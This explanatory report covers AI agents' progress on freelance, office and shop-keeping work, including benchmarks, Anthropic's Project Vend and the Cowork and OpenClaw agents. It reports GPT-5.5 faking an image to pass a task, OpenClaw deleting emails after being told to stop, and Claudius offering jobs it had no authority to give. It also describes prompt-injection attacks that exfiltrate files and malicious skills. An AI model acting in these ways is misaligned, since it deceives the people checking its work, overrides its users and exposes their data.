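Besides better models, the newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that critiqued their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, which costs more to run, and $50 for the other models. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with the $50 limit, twice the best result in February.

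If Fable 5 used its whole budget every time, each project it completed successfully would cost about $950, including the failed attempts, while freelancers charged an average of $633. Somebody would also have to inspect all the failures, and an AI model can't yet do that reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge that gave realistic scores to older models but rated GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and its 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, which is the kind of computer use that agents do badly.

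The latest figures for the other two tests are harder to interpret. Mercor lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on APEX-Agents, but Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* explains that the ranking now uses the average share of items an agent gets right. January's best score on that measure was already 39.5%, so comparing 82.4% with the old 24.0% would greatly exaggerate the gain. GPT-6 Astra's 56.3% is a better guide. It is the share of tasks the model got right on all four attempts, so its score on a single attempt must be at least that high. However, the tasks had changed since January.

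Mercor wrote new tasks for GDPval that models could not have seen. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on OpenAI's public tasks and 62.9% on Mercor's new ones. The new tasks may be harder, but models may also have become too familiar with the public ones, which have been online since 2025.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that progress is reaching ordinary work, not only coding. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 judgements of how AI did on over 6,000 job tasks. AI improved steadily across many kinds of work at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. However, the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, which are the tasks most like those agents were already good at.

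None of these tests lets an agent ask the client a question, show a draft or learn an organization's habits. Epoch AI came closer to real work by giving agents tasks that its own staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In February, a researcher there had tried to hand over his job to AI, and it had failed every task. By October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That is fast progress for eight months, although some of the tasks were different.

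### An agent in charge of a shop

A task that lasts a few hours can't show whether an agent could handle a job with returning customers and decisions that cause problems later. To test an agent in such a job, Anthropic and Andon Labs had one called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system. In the first phase, in 2025, it lost money and sold tungsten cubes below cost because employees talked it into discounts. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius".

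Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published on 18 December, describes the experiment's second phase. In this phase Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, so the experiment doesn't test the November models. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers using a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and it opened branches in New York and London.

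Anthropic credits much of the improvement to fixed procedures. In the first phase, Claudius would immediately answer a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Later, its instructions made it research both before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the shop could keep its promises. We can't tell how much each change helped, because the model, tools and instructions all changed and the employees had also grown tired of haggling.

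Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, but this worked less well. Cash cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. The two agents sometimes messaged each other all night about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same weaknesses, so it was a poor check on Claudius's decisions. The critics in the freelance tests had an easier job because they could compare a finished file with a written brief.

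Many of the remaining failures would be alarming in a human shopkeeper:

- An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.
- After hearing about shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was below California's minimum wage.
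- During a vote on a name for the manager, an employee convinced Claudius without evidence that many colleagues had voted his way. Claudius then announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive.

The customers worked at an AI company and enjoyed trying to trick the agent, so an ordinary shop would see fewer such incidents, though no business can choose only honest customers. Anthropic suspects the agents were too generous because it had trained the model to be helpful. People still had to get the agents out of trouble, approve every purchase and stock the shelves.

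### Claude Cowork and OpenClaw

In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which made the technology in Claude Code available to people who don't program. The company had noticed that customers were already using Claude Code for work other than coding. In Cowork, the user chooses a folder and describes a job, such as sorting downloads, turning pictures of receipts into a spreadsheet or drafting a report from notes. The agent plans the steps and works on the files directly. Opus 4.6, running in Cowork, set February's record on the Remote Labor Index but still failed about 96% of the projects.

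OpenClaw gave an agent much more freedom. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and it became very popular in late January. It is free software that runs continuously on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Owners connected it to their email, calendars and web browsers. It could also check for tasks on a schedule, without waiting for a command.

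Both products are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document. A language model receives this material and its user's request as one stream of text, and it may follow commands from either. A useful office assistant needs to read private data, receive text from strangers and send information out. Willison had warned in 2025 that a single hidden instruction can make an agent with all three abilities send the private data to an attacker.

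Researchers found that these agents exposed users to attacks. Within days of Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor showed that instructions hidden in a document could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account. OpenClaw users could install skills written by strangers, and Koi Security found hundreds of malicious ones in the public library. Some led users to install password-stealing software.

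An agent can also do damage without an attacker. In February Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta and a senior researcher on the Remote Labor Index, told OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. It started deleting them anyway and kept going after she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to the computer. Yue blamed compaction, in which an agent replaces earlier context with a summary to save space. Her very large inbox had triggered it, and the summary left out the instruction to wait.

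Careful users responded by giving their agents a separate computer, limited accounts or permission only to write drafts. These precautions work, but they remove much of the benefit. For example, if an agent can't send email, its user still has to read and send the drafts.

Newer models take fewer harmful actions. OpenAI tested several on computer tasks selected to provoke misbehavior. GPT-5.6 Sol caused harmful or unintended results in 22.0% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 2.4%. When a separate system reviewed the agents' actions, the rates fell to 4.3% and 1.8%. OpenAI designed the test and sells both models, and the figures don't show how well either would resist a determined attacker. The reviewing system prevented about four-fifths of Sol's failures, so companies can make delegation considerably safer without waiting for a better model.
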